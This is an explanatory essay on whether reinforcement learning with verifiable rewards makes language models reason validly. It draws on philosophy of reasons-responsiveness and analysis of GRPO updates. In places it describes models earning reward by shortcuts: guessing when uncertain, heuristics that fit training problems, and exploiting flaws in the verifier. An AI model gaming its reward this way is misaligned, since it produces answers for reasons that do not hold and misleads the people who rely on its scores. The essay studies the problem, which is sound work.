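# Whether rewarding correct answers makes language models respond to reasons

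## Responding to reasons, and training on correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models. The model attempts a problem whose answer the developers already have, a program checks the attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers have used RLVR widely since 2024, mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the work. In the standard form, the program checks only the final answer, so two attempts that reach the same correct answer earn the same reward, even if everything before the answer in one of them is gibberish.

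Good reasoning tends to lead to correct answers, so a model rewarded for correct answers might learn to reason well. It might also learn other ways to get the reward, such as memorising answers, guessing, using rules of thumb that happen to fit the training problems, or exploiting a flaw in the checking program. Experiments can help to determine which of these a model has learned, but only once it is clear what it means to respond to reasons.

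### Being right for the wrong reason

Philosophers mostly use the word "reason" to mean a consideration that counts in favour of a response, which can be an action or a belief. Rain is a reason to take an umbrella, and wet pavements are a reason to believe it has rained.

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 underneath, which leaves 1/4. Her answer is correct, but she reached it for the wrong reason. The fraction equals 1/4 because 16 goes into 64 four times, and that fact played no part in what she wrote. A teacher who reads only the last line will give her full marks, and will do the same for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, where striking out the shared digit also works. The method fails on 12/24, where it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

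*Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons* (Safaei 2024) distinguishes acting in accordance with reasons from responding to them, a distinction that goes back to Aristotle and Kant. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a good reputation brings in customers. He takes great care to work out what is fair and charges exactly that, but he cares about fairness only because it is profitable. There is a clear parallel with a model that earns reward for correct answers.

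A good motive does not guarantee that someone is responding to reasons either. Safaei borrows a case from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, in which Jean drives a friend to work to spare her the embarrassment of arriving late. Jean's reason is good and, on this occasion, decisive. But she might have driven her friend just as readily if something far more important had needed attention elsewhere, in which case it is partly luck that she did the right thing. Safaei defends the view that a person responds to a reason only if the fact that it is a reason helps to explain what she does. On this view, a competence, a kind of know-how in handling reasons, secures that link. This competence does not require beliefs *about* reasons, since small children respond to reasons without having the concept of one. One can therefore ask whether a language model responds to reasons before settling whether it has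 beliefs about reasons, or any beliefs at all.

The facts and the evidence can give conflicting reasons. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, discuss someone who orders a gin and tonic and is served a glass of petrol that looks and smells like one. The facts count against drinking it, but the evidence counts in favour. They argue that being reasonable means following the evidence, since nobody is irrational for missing a fact they had no way of knowing. For a language model, the nearest thing to evidence is the problem as posed, together with what the model has already learned. The answer key is closer to the facts. The two usually agree, but a model that reasons perfectly from the problem gets no reward if the key has a misprint, and a wild guess that happens to match the key gets full reward.

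### Receptivity and reactivity

The most developed account of what it takes to respond to reasons comes from work on moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, hold that people control an action in the sense relevant to responsibility when it comes from a mechanism of their own, such as deliberation, that responds to reasons. They divide this responsiveness into receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is choosing in accordance with the reasons recognised. Either can fail without the other. McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, gives the example of a compulsive hand-washer who sees that there are strong reasons to stop but cannot stop, which is a failure of reactivity. Someone too disturbed to tell what reasons there are fails in receptivity.

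Both capacities are dispositions, so they concern what *would* happen in other circumstances and cannot be read off from a single act. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out the definitions. A mechanism is regularly receptive if there are possible scenarios in which

- there is sufficient reason to do otherwise,
- the same kind of mechanism operates, and
- the agent recognises that reason,

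and if these scenarios together form an understandable pattern. It is weakly reactive if in at least one such scenario the agent also does otherwise, for that reason.

The word "pattern" matters because one correct reaction to one changed circumstance is weak evidence of receptivity. Todd and Tognazzini imagine someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 but would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. If the same buyer would not have recognised $6 million as too much, the reaction to $5 million looks like a fluke, and it would be odd to credit the buyer with any grasp of what prices have to do with buying.

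Fischer and Ravizza require much less for reactivity, where a single scenario is enough. They argue that if a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to all of them. Critics have challenged this, and *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) reports a proposal by Michael McKenna to require more than one scenario. For language models a single scenario is surely too low a bar, since almost any model will follow an argument correctly on some prompt. The bar is low because it was meant to mark the minimum for holding a person responsible. The question about training is one of degree, so the extension that Coates and Swenson themselves propose is more useful. They grade the recognition of reasons by how intelligible its pattern is, and reactivity by how far circumstances would have to change before the agent reacted. In their example,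 a depressed friend fails to turn up at the airport. She would have left her flat for a million dollars or because of a fire, so she can react to reasons, but her circumstances would have to change a lot before she did.

Todd and Tognazzini also found a gap in the account. Their character Tony recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except yours, so his record across all possible scenarios is excellent. If the account counts his overall pattern as understandable, it implies that he is responsible for slapping you, though he could not have seen the reason against it. If it does not, it implies that he is not responsible for slapping other people, whose pain he does see. Similarly, a model can have a high average score even though some type of reason makes no difference to its answers in certain cases, and a single accuracy figure cannot rule this out.

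McHugh argues that this account also applies to belief, with little change. A person is responsible for a belief only if the mechanism that produces or sustains it recognises evidence and reacts to it. Paranoid delusions are failures of receptivity, because the person doesn't recognise any counter-evidence as counter-evidence. A prejudice that someone sincerely disowns but still has is a failure of reactivity. Inference is then the special case in which the reasons are premises and the response is a conclusion. Someone who draws a conclusion from a premise that turns out to be false should give up the conclusion unless something else supports it.

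The carry-over brings out a difference that bears directly on training by reward. People can act for an incentive, but as McHugh points out they cannot believe for one. Offer someone a fortune to believe that the sky is green and they will fail, however much they want the money. An incentive to give an answer is not evidence that the answer is true. RLVR does not offer the reward to the model as a reason, though; it uses the reward to reshape the mechanism that produces the answers. So the thing to find out is whether a mechanism shaped by incentives ends up following evidence. There is no contradiction in supposing that it could, and no guarantee that it will. (Some philosophers set stricter conditions on reasoning, such as that the reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion.)

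### How the training works

A language model is a network of numerical weights that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token, given the text so far. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers produce one. In pretraining they adjust the weights, over a corpus that can run to trillions of words, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. After "To be or not to" it should give a high probability to "be". The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Then comes post-training, which typically includes further training on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked. ("Base model" also has a looser use, for a model as it stood before whatever reinforcement learning is under discussion, and that is the sense that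 matters for experiments.)

The most advanced models go through another stage, which teaches them to write out a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The trace might be a few lines of algebra or many pages of attempts and corrections. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can build on its earlier steps. Millière and Buckner cite results that this lets models solve problems that have many dependent steps and that a single pass through the network cannot solve. The trace also looks like a statement of the model's reasons, though it may not be one.

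OpenAI brought this kind of model to wide attention in 2024 with o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and described how it was trained. A central part of the training was rewarding the model for answers that could be verified as correct. Researchers outside the large companies could then do the same sort of training on openly available models, and much of the experimental evidence comes from such training runs.

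The reward itself is very simple. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give the usual form. Call the model's answer y and the stored answer y*. Then

R(y, y*) = 1 if y matches y*, and 0 otherwise.

A verifier is the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. For a mathematics problem, it may compare two numbers, ignoring differences in format. For a programming task, it may run the submitted code against a set of tests. Developers often add a small reward for formatting the output correctly. An update rule then adjusts the language model's weights to increase the average reward.

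When a correct answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0, a method's average reward is its success rate. Suppose a model has two ways of tackling the training problems, a sound method that succeeds on a share *a* of them and a shortcut that succeeds on a share *b*. The reward depends only on these two shares. If *a* is larger, the sound method earns more. Optimists expect this over a varied enough set of problems, because good reasons keep working where shortcuts fail. The pupil who strikes out digits, for example, will do badly on a paper of ordinary fractions. If the shares are equal, both methods earn the same. If the sound method is long and easy to get wrong, *b* may be larger, and then the shortcut earns more. Puri and colleagues mention a related effect, that the binary reward gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being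 correct earns 0.1 on average, while an honest "I don't know" earns 0.

A model rewarded only for correct answers is not necessarily indifferent to reasons. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model only predicts tokens because developers pretrained it to predict tokens. A training objective does not completely describe the system it produces. Likewise, knowing that a model was rewarded only for its answers is not enough to tell whether it learned a good method or a shortcut.

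### Four tests

Together, the account of reasons and the account of the reward suggest four tests that would show the difference. The pupil with her fractions can illustrate all of them.

The first two tests come from receptivity. An understandable pattern of recognition has to include both indifference to irrelevant features and sensitivity to relevant ones. In the *stability test*, the answer should stay the same when irrelevant features change. The pupil should still answer 1/4 when given 32/128, which is the same quantity in different digits, but striking out the 2s leaves 3/18, which is 1/6. In the *sensitivity test*, the answer should change in the right way when relevant features change. If she is given 12/24, which is twice as large, her answer should change to 1/2, but striking out the 2s gives 1/4 again.

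Passing only one of these tests doesn't show much, because a model that gave the same answer to everything would be perfectly stable, and one that changed its answer with every change of wording would be very sensitive. Failures also need careful interpretation. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a given occasion, and Millière and Buckner point out that a system can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, if the altered problem also involves harder arithmetic, the model may get it wrong only because of the arithmetic.

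The *dependence test* comes from reactivity. It checks whether the answer depends on the reasons offered for it. Suppose the pupil writes "divide top and bottom by 16" beside her answer but got it by striking out the sixes. Her stated reason is good and her answer is correct, but she didn't reach the answer through that reason. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation. Meylan (2019), in *The Reasons-Responsiveness Account of Doxastic Responsibility and the Basing Relation*, argues against McHugh that a belief can be responsive to reasons in McHugh's sense without the believer being responsible for it. Whether or not that is right about responsibility, dependence needs its own test, because a model could answer any number of altered problems correctly without its answers depending on the reasons in its trace. The direct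 way to check is to alter or remove the stated reasons and see whether the answer changes.

The last test is the *shortcut test*, which is the shopkeeper's case. The model should keep to good reasons even when a bad route would earn the same reward. Suppose the pupil knows both how to divide and the trick with the digits, and her paper consists of 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Both methods score four out of four, so someone can't tell which she used without looking at her working or applying a stricter check than the one used for marking. This is the situation *a* = *b* from above, where the reward favours neither method. It is also the hardest of the four to test, because an experimenter who wants to catch a model earning reward by a bad route needs a way to detect it that the verifier lacks.

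A heuristic, or rule of thumb, often gives the correct answer without using the considerations that make it correct. In *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview with Mölder (2025), the philosopher Emma Borg cautions against treating every heuristic as a failure to respond to reasons. She agrees that a mere habit that uses no evidence has nothing to do with reasons, but many heuristics use some of the evidence, and that can be reasonable for a being with limited time. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for 37 × 43. Since 7 × 3 ends in 1, the product must end in 1, and if only one option does, it is the correct one. The last digit is a good reason to choose that option, as far as it goes. The rule adapts correctly if 37 becomes 38, but if 37 becomes 47, the product changes and its last digit doesn't, so the rule can't detect the change. A heuristic can therefore pass the sensitivity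 test for some changes and fail it for others. A result on any of the four tests is only as informative as the range of changes tested.

### Before and after, or two runs side by side

The tests apply to a finished model, so they do not by themselves show what the reward did to it. If a model trained by RLVR fails the stability test, the base model may have failed just as badly or worse, in which case the training did no harm on this point and may have helped. If the model passes, it may have picked up the ability in pretraining. Comparing it with an unrelated model that never had RLVR helps little, because the two will usually differ in size, pretraining data and the rest of their post-training, and any of these could explain a difference in their results.

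Two better designs are to give the same model the same test before and after the training, or to start two runs from one base model and change only the reward. The before-and-after design keeps the model's origins fixed, but it mixes the reward's effect with the effects of everything else that changed during training, such as practice on that type of problem or a new style of output. Matched runs separate these effects, since both runs get the practice.

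Experiments by Puri and colleagues show why it is useful to compare a trained model with both the untrained model and a version trained with the ordinary reward, although they studied the variety of a model's answers and not its reasons. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B with the ordinary binary reward for a single answer and another with a reward for each correct answer in a set. They then asked the untrained model and both trained versions for several answers, and measured how often the first answer was correct. On a medical diagnosis task, the untrained model scored 0.24 and both trained versions scored 0.42. On a programming task, the untrained model scored 0.34, the version with the ordinary reward 0.35 and the version with the set reward 0.49.

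On diagnosis, the third model, trained with the ordinary reward, improved its first answers as much as the set-reward model did, but on programming it hardly improved. Someone who compared only the untrained and set-reward models would have seen a large gain on both tasks and might have credited both gains to the new reward. The comparison between the two trained models is still imperfect because their training prompts also differed, so one practised giving single answers and the other practised giving sets. That practice could explain part of the gain on programming. Few published comparisons are better controlled, and when a company releases no earlier checkpoint of a commercial model, outsiders can't compare the model with its untrained version or with one trained on a different reward.

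## How rewarding answers changes the reasoning that produces them

Most RLVR experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, or a close variant of it. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model. Given a problem x, the model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y, which includes both the reasoning trace and the final answer. Training changes these probabilities, and how the changes are calculated determines much about which kinds of reasoning the reward can encourage.

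### One training step

The model writes a group of outputs for the same problem, often eight or sixteen, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group. The result is the output's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose three out of eight outputs are correct. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The algorithm now adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction

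(1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

where G is the size of the group and ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the probability of output yᵢ fastest. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one become less likely. The same thing then happens with another problem, many thousands of times over.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this rule from older reinforcement learning methods, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which only rescales the update for each problem. They point out that the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all eight outputs are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from problems where some outputs are correct and others are wrong.

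The full algorithm also limits how much a single update can change the model, and it subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the base model. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the whole objective and notes that DAPO, a common variant, drops the penalty.

### Credit for good steps and bad ones

The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training makes an output more likely by making its tokens more likely. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO multiplies the update for every token in an output by the same advantage. Suppose a model makes a sign error in the second line of its working, cancels it with another in the sixth, and gets the correct answer. The update makes both errors more likely. If the model reasons correctly in another output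 but miscopies a digit in the last line, the update makes all the correct steps less likely.

Rewarding correct answers could still teach good reasoning even though it sometimes reinforces mistakes, because a step appears in many outputs and its average effect is what counts. Suppose the model solves a problem 41% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time when it opens with a certain mistake. Out of ten outputs that open with the mistake, two will be correct, with an advantage of +0.59 each (without the division), and eight will be wrong, with −0.41 each. The total is −2.1, so training discourages the mistake overall, even though it encourages it in two outputs.

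Pang and Wang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. They measure a step's progress by how much it changes the probability that the model will reach a correct answer. A step that raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.5 has a progress of 0.2, and one that lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1 has a progress of −0.2. They show that with large groups, the average GRPO update credits each step in proportion to its progress, even though no single update does.

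The groups used in practice aren't large, however. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) separates the update for a token into the token's own contribution and the credit that spills over from the other tokens, and argues that in a long output the spillover can vary far more than the contribution. Mishra and colleagues suggest that models may therefore learn successful solutions as whole templates and struggle to recombine the parts. They did not test this, because their experiments measured the mathematical structure of the updates and not what the model had learned to do.

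Even with unlimited samples, though, a step can make progress without being valid. The average update credits a step for raising the chance of an answer that the verifier accepts. If a model writes "this resembles a problem whose answer was 12, so I will try 12", and the answer often is 12, the step gets credit. Averaging removes the credit that steps get by accident, but not the credit for steps that reliably produce correct answers for bad reasons.

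### Training as a filter

A second result looks past the single step to where training would end up if it could find the best possible policy. The penalty for moving away from the base model uses a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The best policy is then the one with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

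where β sets how costly it is to move. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, state the solution, which was known from earlier work:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

The new probability of each output is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, the probability of every accepted output grows by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling, while the probability of every rejected output stays the same. If β is 0.5, the factor is about 7.4.

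The factor is the same for all accepted outputs, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the base model writes a sound solution to some problem twice as often as one that reaches the right answer by luck, the optimal policy does too. As β gets smaller, the rejected outputs disappear while the accepted ones keep their proportions. Li and colleagues therefore describe RLVR at its optimum as a filter that removes reasoning ending in a wrong answer, without favouring any of the outputs that remain.

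So the model can become much more accurate without any change in the mix of good and bad reasoning behind its correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that GRPO with a penalty of this kind settles at a higher success rate than the reference model had. The proof covers only how often the model is correct, so it is compatible with that mix staying the same.

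### Three routes to an answer

An invented example shows what the filter result leaves out. A model has three ways to answer the problems in its training set. A valid derivation gives the correct answer 90% of the time and otherwise fails because the model garbles the final line. A heuristic is correct 60% of the time, and a guess 10%. At first, these percentages are the same for every problem.

| Route | Share of outputs | Correct | Share of rewarded outputs | Initial advantage |
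|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation | 20% | 90% | 44% | +0.49 |
| Heuristic | 30% | 60% | 44% | +0.19 |
| Guesswork | 50% | 10% | 12% | −0.31 |

The pass rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.41. The derivation and the heuristic each contribute 0.18, and guesswork contributes 0.05.

If what the model learns on one problem doesn't affect the others, the filter result applies to each problem separately. In the limit, where the model gives only accepted outputs, 44% of them come from the derivation, 44% from the heuristic and 12% from guesswork. The model is then always correct on these problems, but most of its answers still don't come from valid reasoning.

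If the heuristic's failures are concentrated on particular problems, the derivation ends up with a slightly larger share. Suppose the heuristic always works on 60% of the problems and never on the other 40%. On the problems where it works, the heuristic produces 57% of the outputs that pass the filter and the derivation produces 34%. On the rest, the heuristic produces none and the derivation 78%. Averaged over all the problems, the derivation's share is 52% and the heuristic's is 34%, although the filter has not changed the proportions of accepted outputs on any one problem. Li and colleagues warn that pooled shares can drift in this way, and they report theirs problem by problem.

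Learning each problem separately is unrealistic, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes a way of reasoning less likely on one problem usually makes it less likely on similar problems too. The opposite extreme is to treat each route as a single habit that the model uses at the same rate on every problem. How training changes a route then depends on its average advantage, which is its success rate minus the model's overall pass rate (last column of the table). This starts at +0.49 for the derivation, +0.19 for the heuristic and −0.31 for guesswork.

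Early in training, then, the heuristic gains ground along with the derivation, since both beat a 41% average. As guesswork dies out the average goes up, and once it passes 60% the heuristic is worse than average and starts to lose ground. Under a simple rule in which each share grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its advantage, the heuristic climbs from 30% of outputs to about 35%, at which point the derivation has 40%. From then on the heuristic declines towards zero. Someone who examined this model early in training would conclude that the reward was teaching it a heuristic, and someone who examined it late would conclude the opposite. (Li and colleagues derive a similar threshold for wrong answers that a faulty verifier accepts on some problems but not others.)

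If the heuristic never fails on the training problems, the pass rate starts at 53%, and the initial advantages are +0.37 for the derivation, +0.47 for the heuristic and −0.43 for guesswork. Under the same rule, the derivation grows from 20% of outputs to about 31% while guesswork declines. Once the pass rate exceeds 90%, the derivation's garbled final lines put it below average, and the heuristic begins to replace it. The model's score rises throughout. If training eliminates the garbling, both routes succeed every time and receive the same reward.

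Ordinary training can favor one output over another even when both earn the same reward. The filter result describes an optimum with a penalty, but actual training takes small steps, often with little or no penalty. Li and colleagues show that under plain gradient updates on a single problem, if two outputs earn the same reward, the one that is already more likely increases its lead. This drift stops only when the pass rate reaches 100%. In the example, it would favor the heuristic, which started at 30% against the derivation's 20%.

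Small groups can add to this, since an update cannot directly reward an output that the model didn't sample. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group teaches the model something while missing a rare kind of correct output altogether. If the pass rate is μ and the rare kind makes up a share τ of all outputs, the probability is

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

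The first term is the chance that the rare kind doesn't appear, and the other two remove the groups that are all correct or all wrong, which give no training signal. If the pass rate is again 41% and only 2% of outputs reach the correct answer through a valid derivation, the probability that a group has both correct and wrong answers but no valid derivation is 46% for groups of two, 84% for groups of eight, 52% for groups of 32 and below 1% for groups of 256. This probability is close to its highest at the usual group sizes. An update on such a group can lower the probability of the valid derivation while raising the total probability of a correct answer. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that equally rewarded ways of reasoning can become less likely like this in practice and rarely recover, though its experiments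 cover only small models and mathematics.

### A theorem in favour of correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers does encourage good reasoning, and they prove a theorem to support this. They call a reasoning trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let p be the share of outputs with a correct trace. As in the earlier comparison of a sound method with a shortcut, let *a* be the chance that a correct trace leads to a correct answer and *b* the chance that an incorrect trace does. (Their own symbols are α and β, but their β has nothing to do with the penalty.)

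The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that *a* is greater than *b*. Wen and colleagues call this logical coherence and justify it by the logical habits that models pick up in pretraining. The second is that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be reliable, and that its rewards aren't all the same.

The proof is short. The average reward for the group is pa + (1 − p)b. An output with a correct trace earns *a* on average, so its expected advantage is *a* minus that average, divided by the standard deviation σ:

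correct trace: (1 − p)(a − b)/σ

incorrect trace: −p(a − b)/σ

If *a* is greater than *b*, the first is positive and the second is negative. Each update then makes correct traces more likely and incorrect ones less likely on average, even though the verifier does not check the traces.

The three routes satisfy the assumptions at the start, with p at 0.2 and *a* at 0.9. Heuristic and guesswork together produce 80% of outputs and reach the correct answer in 23 of every 80 attempts, so *b* is about 0.29. With σ at 0.49, the expected advantage is about +1.00 for a trace with correct reasoning and −0.25 for one with incorrect reasoning. The share of valid derivations should rise, and under the shared-habit rule it does.

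But the theorem puts everything other than correct reasoning in a single category. Incorrect traces have a negative advantage on average because guesswork lowers the average, even though the heuristic's own advantage is positive. A training run can therefore satisfy the theorem while making one kind of bad reasoning more common. In the example, the gap between *a* and *b* also narrows, because guesswork declines first and most of the remaining incorrect traces use the heuristic. By the time the pass rate reaches 60%, *b* has risen from 0.29 to 0.40, and it continues to rise towards 0.6. Wen and colleagues expect the gap to widen instead, as correct reasoning becomes more reliable and incorrect reasoning reaches the right answer by luck less often.

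With a heuristic of 60% accuracy, this only slows the growth of correct reasoning. With a heuristic that never fails, *b* starts at 0.44, still well below *a*, so the theorem applies and correct reasoning gains. Once the heuristic is more than eight times as common as guesswork, *b* exceeds 0.9 and the assumption fails. From that point, the same equations imply that training makes correct reasoning less common. Logical coherence can therefore hold at the start of a run and fail as training succeeds, so establishing it for the base model is not enough.

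The format of the questions also affects the gap. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer by chance much more often when there are only a few options than when the question is open. If the problems in the example were true-or-false, so that guesses were right half the time, the gap before training would be 0.36 instead of 0.61.

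Suppose that on a hard problem only 1% of outputs contain a correct trace, which leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, while the other 99% succeed 5% of the time. The theorem's assumption that correct traces succeed more often easily holds. Yet about 85% of the rewarded outputs contain bad reasoning, and only about one in thirteen groups of eight outputs includes a correct trace. Of the groups without one, about two-thirds contain only wrong answers and produce no update. In the remaining third, the update favours bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer over bad reasoning that didn't. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about averages over large groups, but about four in five updates come from groups with no correct trace.

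There is some evidence that rewarding correct answers improves the reasoning behind them, but not on every problem. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) looked only at outputs that reached the correct answer, and found that their reasoning was worse on problems the model had rarely solved before training. On problems the model could learn, the reasoning improved substantially early in the run. On many of the problems it could not learn, the reasoning behind correct answers stayed poor, even when the model trained only on the learnable ones.

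Wen and colleagues acknowledge that logical coherence may fail in some cases. Training can strengthen a mistaken bias in the base model if that bias happens to give correct answers. They also tracked a training run on Qwen2.5-32B, using a smaller model to judge the traces. The share of correct answers that came with correct reasoning rose steadily on both easy and hard problems, as the theorem predicts. After 180 steps the model got nearly all the easy problems right, but a substantial fraction of its outputs still contained flawed reasoning. On the hard problems, correct answers increased faster than correct reasoning. A judge model makes mistakes, and the run had no comparison with a different reward, so these results support the direction the theorem predicts more than the mechanism behind it.

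The guarantee also covers only the problems in the training set. This is a large gap for reason-responsiveness, because recognising a reason means recognising it in new circumstances. Wen and colleagues say that the guarantee does not ensure that the reasoning will generalise to other problems, and they treat that as a question for experiment. Their own measurements on competition problems, where an answer counts only if its trace is also correct, suggest that it sometimes does.

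### Whether varied problems select for valid reasoning

The natural way to close the gap is to train on more varied problems. Like the pupil's trick of striking out digits, a heuristic that does well on a narrow set of problems should do badly on a wider one. This would lower *b* and leave *a* unchanged.

The three-route example shows how much variety this takes. If the derivation succeeds 90% of the time, training favors it over a heuristic only when the heuristic fails on more than 10% of the training problems. If the heuristic fails on 20%, the model will eventually drop it, but only after the pass rate has risen above 80%. How quickly this happens depends on the difference between the two success rates, so a heuristic that is almost as good as the derivation takes a long time to disappear, and training may well stop before it does.

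A deeper problem is that the model can take different routes on different tasks. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It used an invented arithmetic, with arbitrary symbols for the numbers 0 to 10, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of a series of operations. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards, applying the operations in order, which suits the first type of problem, or backwards, undoing them from the end, which suits the second.

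Before any reinforcement learning, researchers trained one version of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture. All three solved about 80% of short problems. The researchers then trained each version with GRPO on longer problems, rewarding only the final answer. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. The mixed version reached at least 95% on both types of problem, mostly because it had learned to reason forwards on one and backwards on the other. When 90% of the training problems were of the forward type, about 90% of its solutions were too, so it had matched its method to the problem instead of settling on whichever method did better overall.

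This is good evidence that an outcome reward can select between ways of reasoning, because the three runs used the same problems and reward and differed only in what the model knew beforehand. It is not evidence that the reward selects for validity, because both methods were valid and the reward selected whichever succeeded more often on each type of problem.

The same ability weakens the argument from variety. If a model can tell from a problem's wording whether the heuristic will work, it can use the heuristic where it works and the derivation elsewhere, without losing any reward. Adding problems on which the heuristic fails will therefore eliminate it only if those failures are hard to predict without doing the reasoning.

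Pang and Wang studied a case where the choice of method depended on the problem in this way. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that transforms strings of digits, and an output, and asked it for inputs that would produce that output. The model could derive the inputs by working backwards through the code, or it could try whole strings one after another, which they call enumeration. Most functions in the study could produce the same output from many inputs, and the training problems asked for two such inputs. After training, the model solved about 90% of problems of this kind, including problems with functions it had not seen, and it used derivation on about 85% of them.

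The model's use of derivation fell below 50% on three of the four harder problem sets. On the hardest set, where input and output differed in length, it solved 6% of the problems. In most of its failures, it looped, trying string after string until it ran out of space. A second version of the model trained on an equal mix of the original kind of problem and problems with exactly one solution. It did about as well as the first version on the original problems, but it used derivation almost twice as often on the harder ones and solved far more of them.

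Pang and Wang explain the difference through credit for progress. When many strings are correct, enumeration (trying strings out) succeeds fairly often, so the reward favours derivation only slightly. When only one string is correct, enumeration hardly ever succeeds, and the difference in credit is much larger. The single-solution problems were less like the final test than the original ones were, and they were not clearly harder. In separate experiments, Pang and Wang found that neither more diverse nor more difficult training tasks were the main explanation for the improvement. Training on problems where enumeration failed was what helped. Cutting the space for each answer from 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and adding constraints on individual digits also put enumeration at a disadvantage, and both changes increased the use of derivation.

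They also found signs that the two versions chose their methods differently. Before the first version had written any reasoning, a simple classifier reading its internal state could predict better than chance whether it would derive or enumerate. For the second version, the classifier could do this only after the model had gone through the function's code, as one would expect if its choice depended on what the code required. This correlation doesn't show what caused the choice. In addition, a language model sorted the traces into derivation and enumeration, and all of these results come from one artificial task.

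The model did not always become more accurate when it used derivation more often. When trained on three single-solution problems for every ordinary one, it used derivation more than with any other mixture, but it was less accurate than when trained on equal numbers of each. It chose the better method but made mistakes carrying it out, such as errors in modular arithmetic, and it had had less practice at finding several solutions to the same problem.

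## Whether the training adds reasoning or selects what was already there

The filter result describes an optimum at which RLVR only rescales the probabilities of outputs the base model could already produce. Training runs don't have to end at that optimum, so it takes experiments to find out whether a trained model can do anything its base model couldn't. Researchers usually give the base model many attempts at each problem and see whether it matches the trained model.

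### Giving the base model more attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is over 99%. After training, the model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 has risen to 45% and its pass@128 has fallen to 50%.

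In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern on every benchmark they tried. For mathematics, they mainly compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 base model and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The trained versions scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128.

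Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning comes from their base models and is limited by them. On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. On the Minerva benchmark, training a 7B model increased both the number of problems it almost always solved and the number it never solved. In a check of only two problems, they also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found them about as likely as the base model's own more probable outputs.

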